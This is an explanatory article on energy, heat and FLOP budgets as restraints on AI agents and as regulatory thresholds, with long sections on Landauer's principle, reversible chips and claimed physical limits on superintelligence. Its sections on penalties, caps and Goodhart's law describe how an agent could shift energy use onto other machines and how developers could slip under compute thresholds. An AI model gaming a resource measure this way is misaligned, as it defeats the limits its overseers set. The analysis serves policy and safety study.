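# Energy, Heat and Compute as Budgets for AI Systems and as Thresholds in AI Law

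## What is measured, and what a budget would do with it

A physical budget for an AI system limits the electrical energy it uses, the heat it gives off, or the number of arithmetic operations its computers carry out, all of which engineers can measure. The idea appears in two fairly separate literatures. In AI safety research, it is a way to restrain an agent (a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal) by penalizing its use of resources or capping it. In law, it is a way to identify models that deserve scrutiny. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. In both cases, the measured quantity is a proxy for something nobody knows how to measure, such as how capable a system is or how much it could change the world.

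### Energy, power and heat

The joule is the unit of energy, and lifting a small apple one metre takes about one joule. A watt is a rate of one joule per second, so a 10-watt lamp uses 36,000 joules in an hour. Electricity companies bill in watt-hours. A watt-hour is one watt sustained for an hour, or 3,600 joules, and a gigawatt-hour (GWh) is a billion watt-hours, or $3.6 \times 10^{12}$ joules.

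A machine uses up free energy, the part of the total energy that can still do work such as turning a motor or switching a transistor. The total itself never changes, because energy is only converted or moved elsewhere. At a fixed temperature $T$, the free energy is $F = U - TS$, where $U$ is the total energy and $S$ is the entropy, a measure of how widely the energy has spread over the microscopic motions of the material. A bath of water at room temperature holds far more energy than a phone battery, but it cannot charge the phone, because the water is no warmer than the room and so none of that energy can do work.

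Dissipation is the loss of free energy as heat. Nearly all the electricity that enters a data centre leaves it this way, so the electricity meter also measures, approximately, the heat given off. (Landauer's principle sets a minimum amount of heat for erasing one bit of information, and present chips produce far more than that.) Machines that act on the world can draw much more energy than they dissipate. For example, a pump that fills a hilltop reservoir dissipates only some of the energy it draws, because the raised water can still drive a turbine. An energy limit for such a machine has to specify whether it counts energy drawn or energy dissipated.

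### Operations, totals and rates

Computers store most of the numbers in an AI model in floating-point form, a binary version of scientific notation. One addition or multiplication of two such numbers is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Training a model means adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, using a huge body of data. Training compute is the total FLOP for the whole process, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures hardware speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) illustrates the difference with the NVIDIA A100, a chip that can do 312 trillion operations a second and performs about $1.9 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP if it runs for a week.

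A rule that limits a rate, for example by confining a developer to slow hardware, delays a large job but doesn't stop a patient developer from finishing it. A rule that limits the total stops a job that exceeds it, however fast the job runs, but lets the owner of an enormous data centre use the whole allowance within days. Limiting the rate matters if the worry is that events will move too fast for the people overseeing them, while limiting the total matters if the worry is about what the job finally produces.

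A power cap can also slow a training run while reducing the total energy it uses, which a rule-writer might not expect. *AI Application Benchmarking* (2026) tested NVIDIA's H100, the successor to the A100, at different power limits. Language-model training got the most work out of each joule at a limit of 400 watts, well under the 700 watts the chip can draw. A developer with a fixed energy allowance could use the saving to train for more FLOP.

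The physical work behind one FLOP also varies, because a chip can represent each number with 64 bits, 16, or fewer, trading accuracy for speed. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, explain that 16-bit arithmetic is generally faster than 32-bit arithmetic and needs less silicon and half the memory, and that NVIDIA's recent designs support formats as small as 4 bits. By NVIDIA's specifications, an H100 does 67 trillion operations a second at 64-bit precision and roughly thirty times as many at 8-bit precision, within the same 700 watts. A rule that treats every FLOP alike therefore ignores how much physical work each one took.

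### Converting operations into energy

Take a training run of $10^{26}$ FLOP, a round figure that American rules have used as a threshold. Assume chips that each do $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful FLOP/s and draw 1.4 kilowatts apiece, with servers and cooling included. Then

$$\frac{10^{26}\ \text{FLOP}}{4 \times 10^{14}\ \text{FLOP/s}} = 2.5 \times 10^{11}\ \text{chip-seconds}$$

$$2.5 \times 10^{11}\ \text{s} \times 1{,}400\ \text{J/s} = 3.5 \times 10^{14}\ \text{J} \approx 97\ \text{GWh}$$

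That is about a month's work for 100,000 chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) compares 300 megawatts to the power used by 250,000 households. A site drawing that much would use 97 GWh in 13.5 days.

Both assumptions hold up reasonably well. The H100's advertised speed at 16-bit precision is 1,979 trillion FLOP/s, but according to the Tübingen ML Cloud, a German computing service, that figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut for calculations in which half the numbers are zero. Without it the peak is about 989 trillion. Real runs are well below even that, partly because chips wait for data and for one another. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 400 trillion per chip on 16,384 H100s, or 41% of peak, which matches the assumption. The much smaller runs in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reached 558 trillion. A newer chip does not necessarily run closer to its peak. The *Beam Model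 Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% of peak for a run on NVIDIA's B300, or about 470 trillion useful FLOP/s from a chip with more than twice the H100's peak.

The power formula in Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a methods page from a research institute that tracks AI trends, multiplies the chip's 700 watts by 1.82 for the rest of the server and equipment and by 1.14 for cooling and other losses in the building, which gives 1.45 kilowatts. For sites with newer NVIDIA systems at peak load, Epoch AI puts the combined multiplier at 2.44, which would mean 1.7 kilowatts for a 700-watt chip. At 1.7 kilowatts, the run uses nearly 120 GWh. At the original 1.4 kilowatts and the faster 558 trillion FLOP/s, it uses about 70 GWh. The 97 GWh estimate is therefore accurate to within roughly 30% for hardware of this generation.

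The conversion between energy and compute is far off for other generations of chips. If a run of $10^{26}$ FLOP takes 97 GWh, chips ten times as efficient would do it on 9.7 GWh, or do $10^{27}$ FLOP on 97 GWh. Such a gain is quite ordinary. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026) reports that a trillion 16-bit operations take 14.14 joules on NVIDIA's leading chip from 2016, 1.28 joules on the one from 2020 and 0.44 joules on the one from 2024, counting only the chip board. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) reports a 40% yearly improvement, and at that rate a tenfold gain takes about seven years.

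As chips become more efficient, a fixed energy budget permits more computation each year, while a fixed FLOP budget permits the same computation for less electricity, so the two diverge even if they start out equivalent. A government worried about its power grid would want an energy budget, while one worried about what large computations produce would have reason to prefer a FLOP budget. More efficient chips have not reduced total energy consumption. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that, as of 2025, the power needed to train frontier models was doubling every year because developers' demand for compute grew faster than efficiency.

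### A price, a cap or a trigger

A designer can write the quantity into an agent's objective as a penalty. In the simplest version, the agent maximizes its reward minus $\lambda E$, where $E$ is the energy it uses and $\lambda$ is the penalty per joule. Someone has to choose $\lambda$, and the agent will ignore its energy use if $\lambda$ is too low and do best by doing nothing if it is too high. This use also places the greatest demands on the measure, because the agent weighs every joule against some gain, so an error anywhere on the scale can change what it does. The energy figure must also include energy used elsewhere as a result of the agent's choices, or the agent gains by having another machine do the work.

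A cap enforced from outside needs a meter that the capped party cannot alter and a person or mechanism able to stop the work when the allowance runs out, but it does not need a price. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose something close to this for whole companies. Each company would log all its computing in GPU-hours (one AI chip running for one hour) and disclose what share goes to making models more capable. In their illustration, that share is 66% without a limit and 20% with one. An old chip does far less arithmetic in an hour than a new one, so their scheme also needs a rule for adding up GPU-hours from different chips.

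The third use is as a legal trigger, where crossing the threshold only brings duties into force. Heim and Koessler argue that compute should serve as an "initial filter" to select models for a regulator to examine, and that the examination should determine what the developer must do. The filter can be crude, since a harmless model that crosses the threshold only brings its developer some paperwork and testing. But the regulator and the developer both need to know the number early, and FLOP suits this better than joules. Meta fixed a budget of $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP for its largest Llama 3 model and chose the model's size to fit, whereas the electricity needed for the same training depends on which chips the company uses and how well it keeps them busy.

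### Why physical measures appeal, and where they need a boundary

Much of the appeal of energy and compute budgets is that people can agree on how many joules an AI system used even if they disagree about what counts as harm. An inspector can also add up the joules or FLOP used in ten buildings, whereas adding up ten scores on a reasoning test makes no sense. Outsiders can take these measurements too. Heim and Koessler point out that a company that rents out computers can confirm how much computing a customer used without learning any trade secrets.

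Developers usually calculate FLOP from the model's design rather than measuring it directly. The *Beam* report multiplies the number of parameters active for each token (a word or piece of a word) by six, leaves out one component worth about 2% of the total, and excludes operations that the chips repeated to save memory. These conventions are sensible, but other developers could reasonably choose different ones.

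Energy readings raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. Every total needs an accounting boundary, a decision about which energy or computation to count as the system's. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, calculated the energy used by the median text prompt to Google's Gemini assistant in two ways. They got 0.10 watt-hours when they counted only the AI chips in the most efficient tenth of data centres, and 0.24 when they counted everything they considered material across all sites. Part of the gap comes from the choice of sites, since the AI chips alone used 0.14 watt-hours when all sites were included. Ordinary processors and memory, idle standby machines and building overhead used the remaining 0.10. Even the larger figure leaves out the energy used by model training, the external network and the user's phone.

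A factor of 1.7 matters more for a limit than for a power bill, because whoever draws the boundary can bring a system under the limit without changing the system. Some boundaries are also not physical. Dean and Larsen have to separate research that raises capabilities from other research, and no instrument can do that, since a GPU-hour is the same in both. Choosing the boundary therefore requires some of the judgement that metering seemed to make unnecessary.

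### Two tests for a proxy

A proxy is a measurable quantity that people use in place of the one they care about. A physical budget works as a proxy only if the quantity it limits tracks what matters, and continues to do so once someone is trying to keep that quantity low.

Energy tracks results poorly because the same result can take very different amounts of it. Anders Sandberg's *Energetics of the brain and AI* gives the example of summing a thousand numbers, which takes a person an hour but is a trivial operation for a computer. The energy used can also change quickly within one product. Elsworth and colleagues report that energy per median Gemini prompt fell 33-fold in a year, mostly through improvements to the models, but this doesn't imply that the answers became 33 times less useful. Compute is a better measure, since models trained with more of it have tended to be more capable, but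 Heim and Koessler still call it "an imperfect proxy for risk".

A measure is harder to keep reliable under pressure. Goodhart's law, as quoted in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025), is that "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". How badly the measure fails depends on how its errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) uses a very simple model, $M = G + \xi$, where $G$ is the goal, $M$ is the measure and $\xi$ is the discrepancy between them. If the discrepancies follow a normal distribution, huge ones practically never occur, and maximizing $M$ does little damage. If huge discrepancies are common enough (their distribution has a power-law tail thicker than the goal's), the correlation between $M$ and $G$ turns negative among the highest values of $M$, and pushing $M$ higher harms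 the goal.

Under a compute limit, developers try to lower the measured number rather than raise it. Let $G$ be a model's capability and $M$ its compute reading, both on suitable scales. If the errors in $M$ are light-tailed, a model with a very low $M$ almost always has a low $G$. If they are heavy-tailed, many of the lowest values of $M$ are badly wrong. Developers also deliberately look for methods that give a high $G$ at a low $M$, so the errors are not random.

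*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems in the theory of agents, lists four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, two of which matter most for budgets. In the extremal case, strong optimization pushes a system into conditions where the proxy no longer correlates with the goal, and weaker optimization may have given no warning. This is the danger for an agent whose objective penalizes energy use. In the adversarial case, someone with different aims manipulates the proxy, which is the danger for caps and laws.

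Heim and Koessler think training compute holds up fairly well against circumvention, because a developer who cuts compute to avoid a rule will generally end up with a weaker and so less risky model. They class better algorithms as gradual technical progress, not circumvention. That seems a fair description of motives, but the proxy still fails if a developer learns to build the same model with a tenth of the compute, because the model then falls below the threshold whatever the reason for the research. Accurate metering would not fix this. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic scheme would not withstand "significant adversarial pressure", and they estimate that stronger auditing could hold the error to about 6%. That figure measures how accurately a company's GPU-hours are reported and classified, not how much capability the company gets from each hour.

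## Landauer's principle: the least heat a computation must give off

Because chips keep getting more efficient, an energy cap can guarantee a limit on computation only if physics sets a minimum energy per operation. The usual candidate is Landauer's principle, that erasing one bit of information in surroundings at temperature $T$ gives off at least $kT \ln 2$ of heat. Here $T$ is in kelvins (300 K is a warm room) and $k$ is Boltzmann's constant, $1.38 \times 10^{-23}$ joules per kelvin. Rolf Landauer set out the argument in 1961 in *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process*.

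### Deriving the bound

Landauer modelled a bit as a particle in one of two valleys separated by a hill. The left-hand valley represents 0 and the right-hand valley represents 1. Erasing the bit means putting the particle in the right-hand valley, wherever it started.

This would take no net energy if the procedure could depend on the particle's position. A particle on the right can stay where it is. A particle on the left needs a push over the hill, but a brake on the far side can recover that energy. Computer circuits, however, use the same procedure whatever the bit's value, and Landauer showed that without friction, no single procedure can bring the particle to rest on the right from both starting positions. The laws of mechanics also hold when time runs backwards. In reverse, a particle at rest on the right would have to end up sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, despite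 starting from the same place under the same forces. Mechanics rules that out, so some energy has to become heat.

The amount follows from entropy, which is $k \ln W$ for a system with $W$ equally likely states. Before the erasure the bit has two such states and an entropy of $k \ln 2$. Afterwards it has one state and an entropy of zero. The second law of thermodynamics forbids a fall in total entropy, so the surroundings must gain at least the $k \ln 2$ that the bit lost. Surroundings at temperature $T$ gain $Q/T$ of entropy when they absorb heat $Q$, and therefore

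$$\frac{Q}{T} \ge k \ln 2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad Q \ge kT \ln 2 \approx 2.87 \times 10^{-21}\ \text{J at 300 K}$$

Landauer added that his reasoning "gives no guarantee that this minimum is in fact achievable".

The argument covers every logically irreversible operation, meaning one whose output does not determine its inputs. An AND gate, for example, takes two bits and returns 1 only if both are 1, so an output of 0 leaves three possible inputs. If all four inputs are equally likely, the gate loses 1.19 bits and must give off at least $0.82\,kT$. (Landauer works through a small machine built around an AND and gets $1.18\,kT$, but 1.18 is the loss in bits, and he seems to have left out the factor of $\ln 2$.)

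The familiar formula also assumes that 0 and 1 are equally likely. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert, a physicist at the Santa Fe Institute, gives the general minimum for a single heat bath as $kT$ times the drop in entropy. Erasing a bit that is 1 nine times out of ten could give off as little as $0.33\,kT$ of heat, but only with a procedure designed for those odds. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025), a review, describes an experiment in which erasing an asymmetric memory, one with two unequal valleys, took less work than $kT \ln 2$.

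Cooling a chip lowers the minimum heat from erasing a bit, but it doesn't lower the minimum total once the refrigerator's energy is counted. At 3 K, the erasure can give off a hundredth as much heat as at 300 K. Even a perfect refrigerator needs 99 joules of work to move each joule of heat from 3 K to a room at 300 K. With such a refrigerator, the minimum total heat released into the room is again exactly $kT \ln 2$ per bit, where $T$ is room temperature.

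### Measuring the heat from one bit

For fifty years nobody tested the principle directly, because the heat is so small. Bérut, Arakelyan and colleagues (2012), in *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle linking information and thermodynamics*, tested it by building Landauer's particle. They put a silica bead 2 micrometres wide in water and held it with a laser that jumped between two points 10,000 times a second. The bead moved too slowly to follow the jumps, so the laser in effect gave it two valleys 0.9 micrometres apart. At full laser power the hill between them was more than $8\,kT$ high, and the bead would have taken about 3,000 seconds to cross it by chance.

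To erase the bit, the team lowered the hill to $2.2\,kT$ over one second. They then moved the water cell so that drag pushed the bead towards the chosen valley with a force that rose steadily for a time $\tau$. After that, they raised the hill again over another second. A camera recorded the bead's position 502 times a second, and the team calculated the heat from the force and the bead's movement, typically averaging over more than 600 cycles.

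The average heat fell as $\tau$ increased and levelled off near $kT \ln 2$. Single cycles sometimes gave off less, because random kicks from the water did some of the work, but the average did not drop below the bound. *Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015) gives a fuller account and fits the average heat as $kT \ln 2 + B/\tau$, with $B = 8.15\,kT$ seconds. A push lasting 10 seconds therefore gives off about $0.8\,kT$ more than the minimum, which more than doubles it, and one lasting 40 seconds gives off $0.2\,kT$ more. Fitting the limiting value as well gave $0.72\,kT$, compared with the theoretical $0.693\,kT$.

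That agreement looks a little closer than the data justify. Each point has an error of $0.15\,kT$, about a fifth of the bound. The average covers only cycles in which the bead reached the intended valley, and it leaves out the heat from lowering and raising the hill, estimated in simulations at around a tenth of the bound. Failed erasures matter because the minimum heat is lower when erasure is unreliable. In the slowest runs, where about 80% of erasures succeeded, the bound is $0.19\,kT$, and the average heat over all cycles was $0.26\,kT$. *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap* (2014) describes a follow-up in which electrical feedback on the particle replaced the laser's valleys.

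For an energy cap, the heat a computation gives off when it erases nothing matters at least as much as the heat from erasure. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) describes an experiment that moved charge slowly through a resistor without erasing any known information and gave off far less heat than $kT \ln 2$.

Some philosophers of physics reject the principle or think it adds nothing. In *Notes on Landauer's principle, reversible computation, and Maxwell's Demon*, Bennett (2003) takes most seriously John Earman and John Norton's objection that it merely restates the second law of thermodynamics. He largely accepts this, and it doesn't weaken the basis for an energy cap, which could rest on the second law just as well. Earman and Norton also describe a program that appears to erase a bit without giving off heat. It branches according to the bit's value, and each branch resets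 a bit whose value is already settled. Bennett replies that both branches then return to the same instruction, after which the machine's state no longer shows which branch it took. This merging maps two possible states to one, and that step must give off the heat.

### Computing without erasing

Landauer thought that useful computers had to erase information. A machine could avoid erasing by recording every intermediate result, but the records would soon fill its memory, and clearing them would give off the heat it had avoided. *Logical Reversibility of Computation* (Bennett, 1973) describes a machine that avoids this problem. It runs the program forwards, recording each step on a history tape, and copies the answer onto a blank tape. It then runs the program backwards, which undoes each step and returns the history tape to blank without erasing any information. Only the input and the answer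 remain.

This takes about twice as many steps as the ordinary program, plus storage for the history. Bennett reduced the storage by splitting the job into segments and clearing the history after each one. For a program of $\nu$ steps whose working memory has $s$ squares, the temporary storage falls to about $2\sqrt{\nu s}$ squares, but the running time doubles again. With $10^{12}$ steps and a million squares of working memory, the temporary storage is two billion squares instead of a trillion.

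Reversible steps can dissipate arbitrarily little energy if they are slow enough. In Bennett's chemical model, a machine that dissipates a small energy $\varepsilon$ per step runs at a fraction $\varepsilon/kT$ of its top speed, so one that dissipates a hundredth of $kT$ per step runs at a hundredth of its top speed. Bennett gives the enzyme that copies DNA into RNA as a natural example of a reversible computer. Living cells run their genetic machinery well above the slow limit, dissipating roughly 5 to 50 $kT$ per step, presumably because the extra speed is worth the energy.

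Wolpert doubts that reversible computing saves energy in a machine that will be reused. As Open Philanthropy records his view, the owner must eventually erase the stored intermediate results and the old input, which cancels the saving. Bennett's backward run seems to avoid the need to erase the intermediate results. The input must still be erased, but the energy needed depends on the input's size, not on the length of the computation. If a training run used $10^{15}$ bits of data, or 125 terabytes, erasing all of it at the Landauer limit would take about three millionths of a joule.

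A better reason to expect each step to use some energy is that real machines make errors. *Energetics of the brain and AI* points out that correcting an accidentally flipped bit means erasing it, and that new memory needs blanking before use. Those erasures set a minimum on the energy a reversible computer uses, but that minimum depends on the error rate, which engineers can lower.

### Reversible chips in 2025 and 2026

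Nearly all processors use CMOS, a transistor technology in which a wire carries a 1 when it is charged and a 0 when it is not. Charging a wire of capacitance $C$ to voltage $V$ through an ordinary switch wastes $\frac{1}{2}CV^2$ as heat, however slowly the input arrives, and discharging it wastes the energy stored on it. An adiabatic circuit raises the voltage gradually instead and later draws the charge back into the power supply. If the rise takes a time $t$ and the path has resistance $R$, the loss is

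$$E \approx \frac{RC}{t}\,CV^2$$

Doubling $t$ halves the loss, until the current that leaks through the transistors in the meantime costs more than the slower ramp saves.

Thornton (2026), in *RENESIS*, explains why adiabatic circuits need reversible logic even though CMOS switching energy is about a million times the Landauer bound. A circuit can return charge to the supply only if it can undo the step that put the charge in place. An adiabatic gate that erases a bit loses the whole switching energy, not just $kT \ln 2$. Reversible logic therefore saves energy even in chips that operate far above Landauer's limit.

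The most advanced hardware seems to be Ice River, a test chip from the London company Vaire Computing. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* reports that in an August 2025 test it drew around 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives an energy-recovery factor of 1.41 for its adding circuit, which is consistent with that saving, and a speed of 500 megahertz. The chip is a long way from an AI processor. Hannah Earley, a co-founder of Vaire, told eeNews Europe that its logic was deliberately simple, just adders and shift registers (circuits that pass bits along a line), and that the second chip would concentrate on logic. Ordinary chips would also achieve a 30% saving in about a year if their efficiency keeps improving by 40% annually.

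Design tools are immature as well. Engineers still lay out most adiabatic circuits by hand, and Thornton found no automated tool that converts an ordinary design into a reversible one with energy as its main criterion. RENESIS is an attempt at one. On 19 circuits not used in its development, its optional optimization steps improved 15, and the median energy was 91% of what the tool produced by default. Thornton expects the technology to suit highly repetitive calculations and thinks a general-purpose processor is unlikely. Vaire is far more optimistic and says on its website that it believes all computation will be reversible in 15 years.

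AI is a plausible first use for reversible chips because its calculations are repetitive and developers can divide them among many chips. Earley told FirstPrinciples that halving the clock speed cuts a chip's energy use by a factor of four. This must mean energy per second, since each operation takes half the energy and the chip does half as many per second. Two such chips then match the original speed on half the power. Ten times as many chips at a tenth of the speed would finish a training run in the same time on a tenth of the energy, as long as leakage stays small. Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* (2025) credits Earley with calculating precisely, in 2022, how a reversible computer's heat depends on its speed.

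Thermodynamic computing uses the thermal noise in a chip's circuits as a source of random samples, which saves the energy that other chips use to suppress noise. Landauer's bound still applies to every bit the chip erases.

### From bits to FLOP

Landauer's bound sets a minimum heat per erased bit, so calculating the minimum heat per FLOP requires an estimate of how many bits a FLOP erases. These estimates differ enormously. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) considers a processor with 4.3 billion transistors. If every transistor discards a bit in each cycle, the chip gives off about a thousand times the minimum heat, and at the historical rate of improvement, processors would reach the limit in under 18 years. Reaching it would take 59 years if a 64-bit computation discards only 64 bits.

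For AI chips, the arithmetic itself suggests a lower figure. Multiplying two 16-bit numbers and keeping a 16-bit result turns 32 bits into 16, so the operation loses about 16 bits. The circuitry erases many more while computing the result. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates that an efficient chip must switch 30 to 3,000 transistors for each 4-bit FLOP, and a 16-bit multiplier needs roughly 16 times as many transistors. Not every switch erases a bit, but 1,000 bits erased per FLOP is a reasonable round number for conventional designs.

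The training run of $10^{26}$ FLOP and 97 GWh worked out earlier uses $3.5 \times 10^{-12}$ joules per FLOP. That is 1.2 billion times the minimum for one bit. If each FLOP erases 1,000 bits, the minimum per FLOP is $2.87 \times 10^{-18}$ joules, and today's chips are above it by a factor of 1.2 million. At that limit, 97 GWh would pay for

$$\frac{3.5 \times 10^{14}\ \text{J}}{2.87 \times 10^{-18}\ \text{J/FLOP}} \approx 1.2 \times 10^{32}\ \text{FLOP}$$

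or about a million times $10^{26}$.

Servers, cooling and idle time account for a factor of about five in the gap. Much of the rest comes from moving data. Ho and colleagues list about 150 femtojoules ($1.5 \times 10^{-13}$ J) for a 16-bit operation and 600 femtojoules for sending a single bit across a chip. Reliability also requires more energy, because thermal noise would constantly flip a transistor that worked right at the Landauer limit. Ho and colleagues put the minimum energy for a reliable irreversible switch at $3 \times 10^{-20}$ to $10^{-18}$ joules, or 10 to 350 times $kT \ln 2$.

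Conventional chips should therefore stop becoming more efficient well short of Landauer's limit. Ho and colleagues estimate that CMOS can become about 200 times as efficient as NVIDIA's H100, for wires and transistors combined, with an uncertainty of roughly a factor of five either way. NVIDIA's leading 2024 chip is already more efficient than the H100, which leaves a factor of about 130. This estimate makes the forecast in Bérut and colleagues' 2012 paper look much too optimistic. They estimated that silicon circuits were only a thousand times above the limit and expected them to reach it within a couple of decades.

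### What an energy cap could guarantee

The table compares how much computation 97 GWh would power under different assumptions with the energy that $10^{26}$ FLOP would need. The row for the CMOS limit assumes that servers and cooling improve at the same rate as the chips.

| Hardware | FLOP from 97 GWh | Energy for $10^{26}$ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Current chips | $10^{26}$ | 97 GWh |
| CMOS limit estimated by Ho and colleagues | $2 \times 10^{28}$ | 0.5 GWh |
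| Landauer limit, 1,000 bits per FLOP | $1.2 \times 10^{32}$ | 80 kWh |
| Landauer limit, 16 bits per FLOP | $8 \times 10^{33}$ | 1.3 kWh |
| Slow reversible logic | no fixed limit | no fixed minimum |

A government that relied on Landauer's principle to guarantee that nobody exceeds $10^{26}$ FLOP would have to cap energy use at 80 kWh, assuming each FLOP erases 1,000 bits. Current chips could do about $8 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP with that much energy, less than half of what a single A100 can do in a week. The cap would prohibit practically all AI training, and a developer with reversible hardware could still exceed $10^{26}$ FLOP while staying under it.

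The CMOS limit gives a more usable figure of half a gigawatt-hour, but it comes from an engineering estimate rather than a law of physics. An energy cap at that level would hold current developers to about $5 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, a two-hundredth of the intended ceiling, to guard against more efficient chips that nobody has built.

The amount of computation an energy cap allows depends mainly on the efficiency of the chips developers can buy, so the regulator has to keep lowering the cap as chips improve. If efficiency improves by 40% a year, a cap meant to hold training runs to $10^{26}$ FLOP has to fall from 97 GWh to 69 GWh after one year and 18 GWh after five. Good reversible chips would make even that schedule inadequate, because a developer could cut the energy for a run by buying more chips and running them more slowly. The regulator would have to limit the number of chips as well.

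## Whether physical limits cap what an AI can do

Some writers put Landauer's principle to a more ambitious use than setting energy caps. They argue that physics already limits how intelligent a machine can become, or how quickly it can improve. The argument has four premises:

1. Thinking requires irreversible operations, which erase information.
2. Each of these operations gives off a minimum amount of heat.
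3. The energy supply is finite, and so is the planet's capacity to shed heat.
4. A given number of operations can produce only so much intelligence.

If all four are true, intelligence has a ceiling. That ceiling would make no practical difference if it were far above anything people might build, so estimating its height matters as much as the argument that it exists.

### Testing the premises

*Information Physics of Intelligence* (2025) presents the first premise as a theorem that every step of inference needs $kT \ln 2$ of energy because it erases a bit. Perrier (2025), in *Watts-Per-Intelligence*, gives a more specific reason. An agent that plans has to compare possible futures and merge them into one decision, and merging or overwriting states is irreversible. Both descriptions fit ordinary computers but not Bennett's reversible machine, which can run any program, including a planner,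 without erasing its intermediate results. The first premise is therefore true of nearly all existing machines, but not of every possible machine that can think.

The second premise is well supported, but the minimum is tiny. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) uses it to cap the growth of a self-improving AI. If a facility draws power $P_{\text{fac}}$, a fraction $\eta$ survives power conversion, and the cooling system moves $\text{COP}$ joules of heat for each joule it uses, then the number of bits the facility can erase per second is at most

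$$\dot{N} \le \frac{\eta}{kT \ln 2} \cdot \frac{\text{COP}}{1+\text{COP}} \cdot P_{\text{fac}}$$

A one-gigawatt site with $\eta = 0.9$ and a COP of 5 delivers about 750 megawatts to its chips, which allows $2.6 \times 10^{29}$ erasures a second. At 1,000 erasures per FLOP, the site could do $10^{26}$ FLOP in 0.4 seconds. Physical limits therefore do cap the site's computing speed, but the cap is about a million times higher than what current chips achieve.

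For the third premise, *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) considers waste heat instead of fuel. The Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space, and fossil and nuclear power add heat beyond what sunlight brings. The paper gives no figure for the limit, but we can estimate one roughly. The Earth absorbs about $1.2 \times 10^{17}$ watts of sunlight, and adding 1% to that would warm it by roughly 0.6 °C, before any feedbacks. That 1% is some 60 times all the energy people use today. With that much power, today's chips could do more than three runs of $10^{26}$ FLOP every second. Heat could eventually constrain an economy that keeps doubling its computing, but we can infer little from that about how capable one system can be.

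The fourth premise has the least support, and most of the disagreement below comes down to it.

### An energy estimate from 2023

Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, calculated how much power a machine far more intelligent than people would need. They multiplied four numbers:

$$E_{\text{ASI}} = E_{\text{brain}} \times f \times G \times s$$

$E_{\text{brain}}$ is the power of one human brain, estimated at 12 watts. The factor $f$ is how much less efficient computers are than brains, $G$ is the number of people the machine must match, and $s$ is the margin by which it must beat them. The margin is set to 3 because a chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a human's. Under these assumptions, outdoing all eight billion people would take $7.78 \times 10^{24}$ watts, about 2% of the Sun's output. Outdoing one person would take $9.7 \times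 10^{14}$ watts, or 800 times the generating capacity of the United States.

Nearly all of this comes from $f$, which they set at $2.7 \times 10^{13}$. They took it from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain in biological detail. Its supercomputer drew 270 kilowatts for more than eight hours to simulate one second of activity in 10 million neurons. Stiefel and Coggan scaled that up to a human brain's 100 billion neurons and compared the result with 12 watts. (Their inputs seem to give $6.5 \times 10^{12}$, but a factor of four hardly matters here.)

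$f$ measures the energy needed to imitate a brain's biology, not the energy needed to get the same results. Stiefel and Coggan assume that equal intelligence takes equally complex computation, which "no clever codes" can get round, just as pulling a cart takes the same work whether an ox or a car does it. But mental tasks don't require a fixed amount of work. Running their method in reverse shows the problem. A person who takes an hour to add a thousand numbers uses about 72 joules of brain energy per addition, while a current chip uses $3.5 \times 10^{-12}$ joules per operation. By that comparison, the brain is $2 \times 10^{13}$ times less efficient than the chip, almost exactly the opposite of what Stiefel and Coggan found.

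Their estimate dates from when they could still describe general AI as a niche within AI research. Since then, language models have solved open research problems in mathematics and taken over much professional programming, without simulating any neurons in biological detail. All the world's data centres together draw a tiny fraction of $9.7 \times 10^{14}$ watts. Google's 2025 figure for a median Gemini text prompt, 0.24 watt-hours, is what a 20-watt brain uses in 43 seconds. Training uses far more energy. The 97 GWh for a run of $10^{26}$ FLOP would power about 28,000 human brains from birth to age 20, though one trained model can then serve millions of users. This evidence doesn't establish how much energy a superintelligence would need, but it does show that $f$ is no guide to it.

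### Diminishing returns and the singularity

On LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate took place, hippke's *Why the technological singularity by AGI may never happen* makes a more careful argument. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The singularity is a runaway process in which such machines improve themselves faster and faster. hippke thinks this process would probably stall, for two reasons.

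The first, to which hippke gives a 90% probability, is that the Landauer limit holds and reversible computing stays impractical, so energy costs about one euro per $10^{22}$ FLOP. The second, at 80%, is that intelligence grows more slowly than compute. Doubling a chip's speed more than doubles its energy use, programs never divide perfectly among processors, and a hundred copies of an agent don't finish most jobs a hundred times faster. In hippke's hypothetical example, an AGI scores 200 points on some scale of intelligence and runs on a kilowatt, and raising its score by a few points might take ten times the power.

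One commenter objected that the price of one euro per $10^{22}$ FLOP reflects assumptions about present technology rather than a physical limit. At 25 cents per kilowatt-hour, computing at the Landauer limit with 1,000 erasures per FLOP would cost about 500 times less. But the argument is doubtful even at hippke's price. Electricity for a run of $10^{26}$ FLOP would cost only 10,000 euros, and a billion euros would buy $10^{31}$ FLOP.

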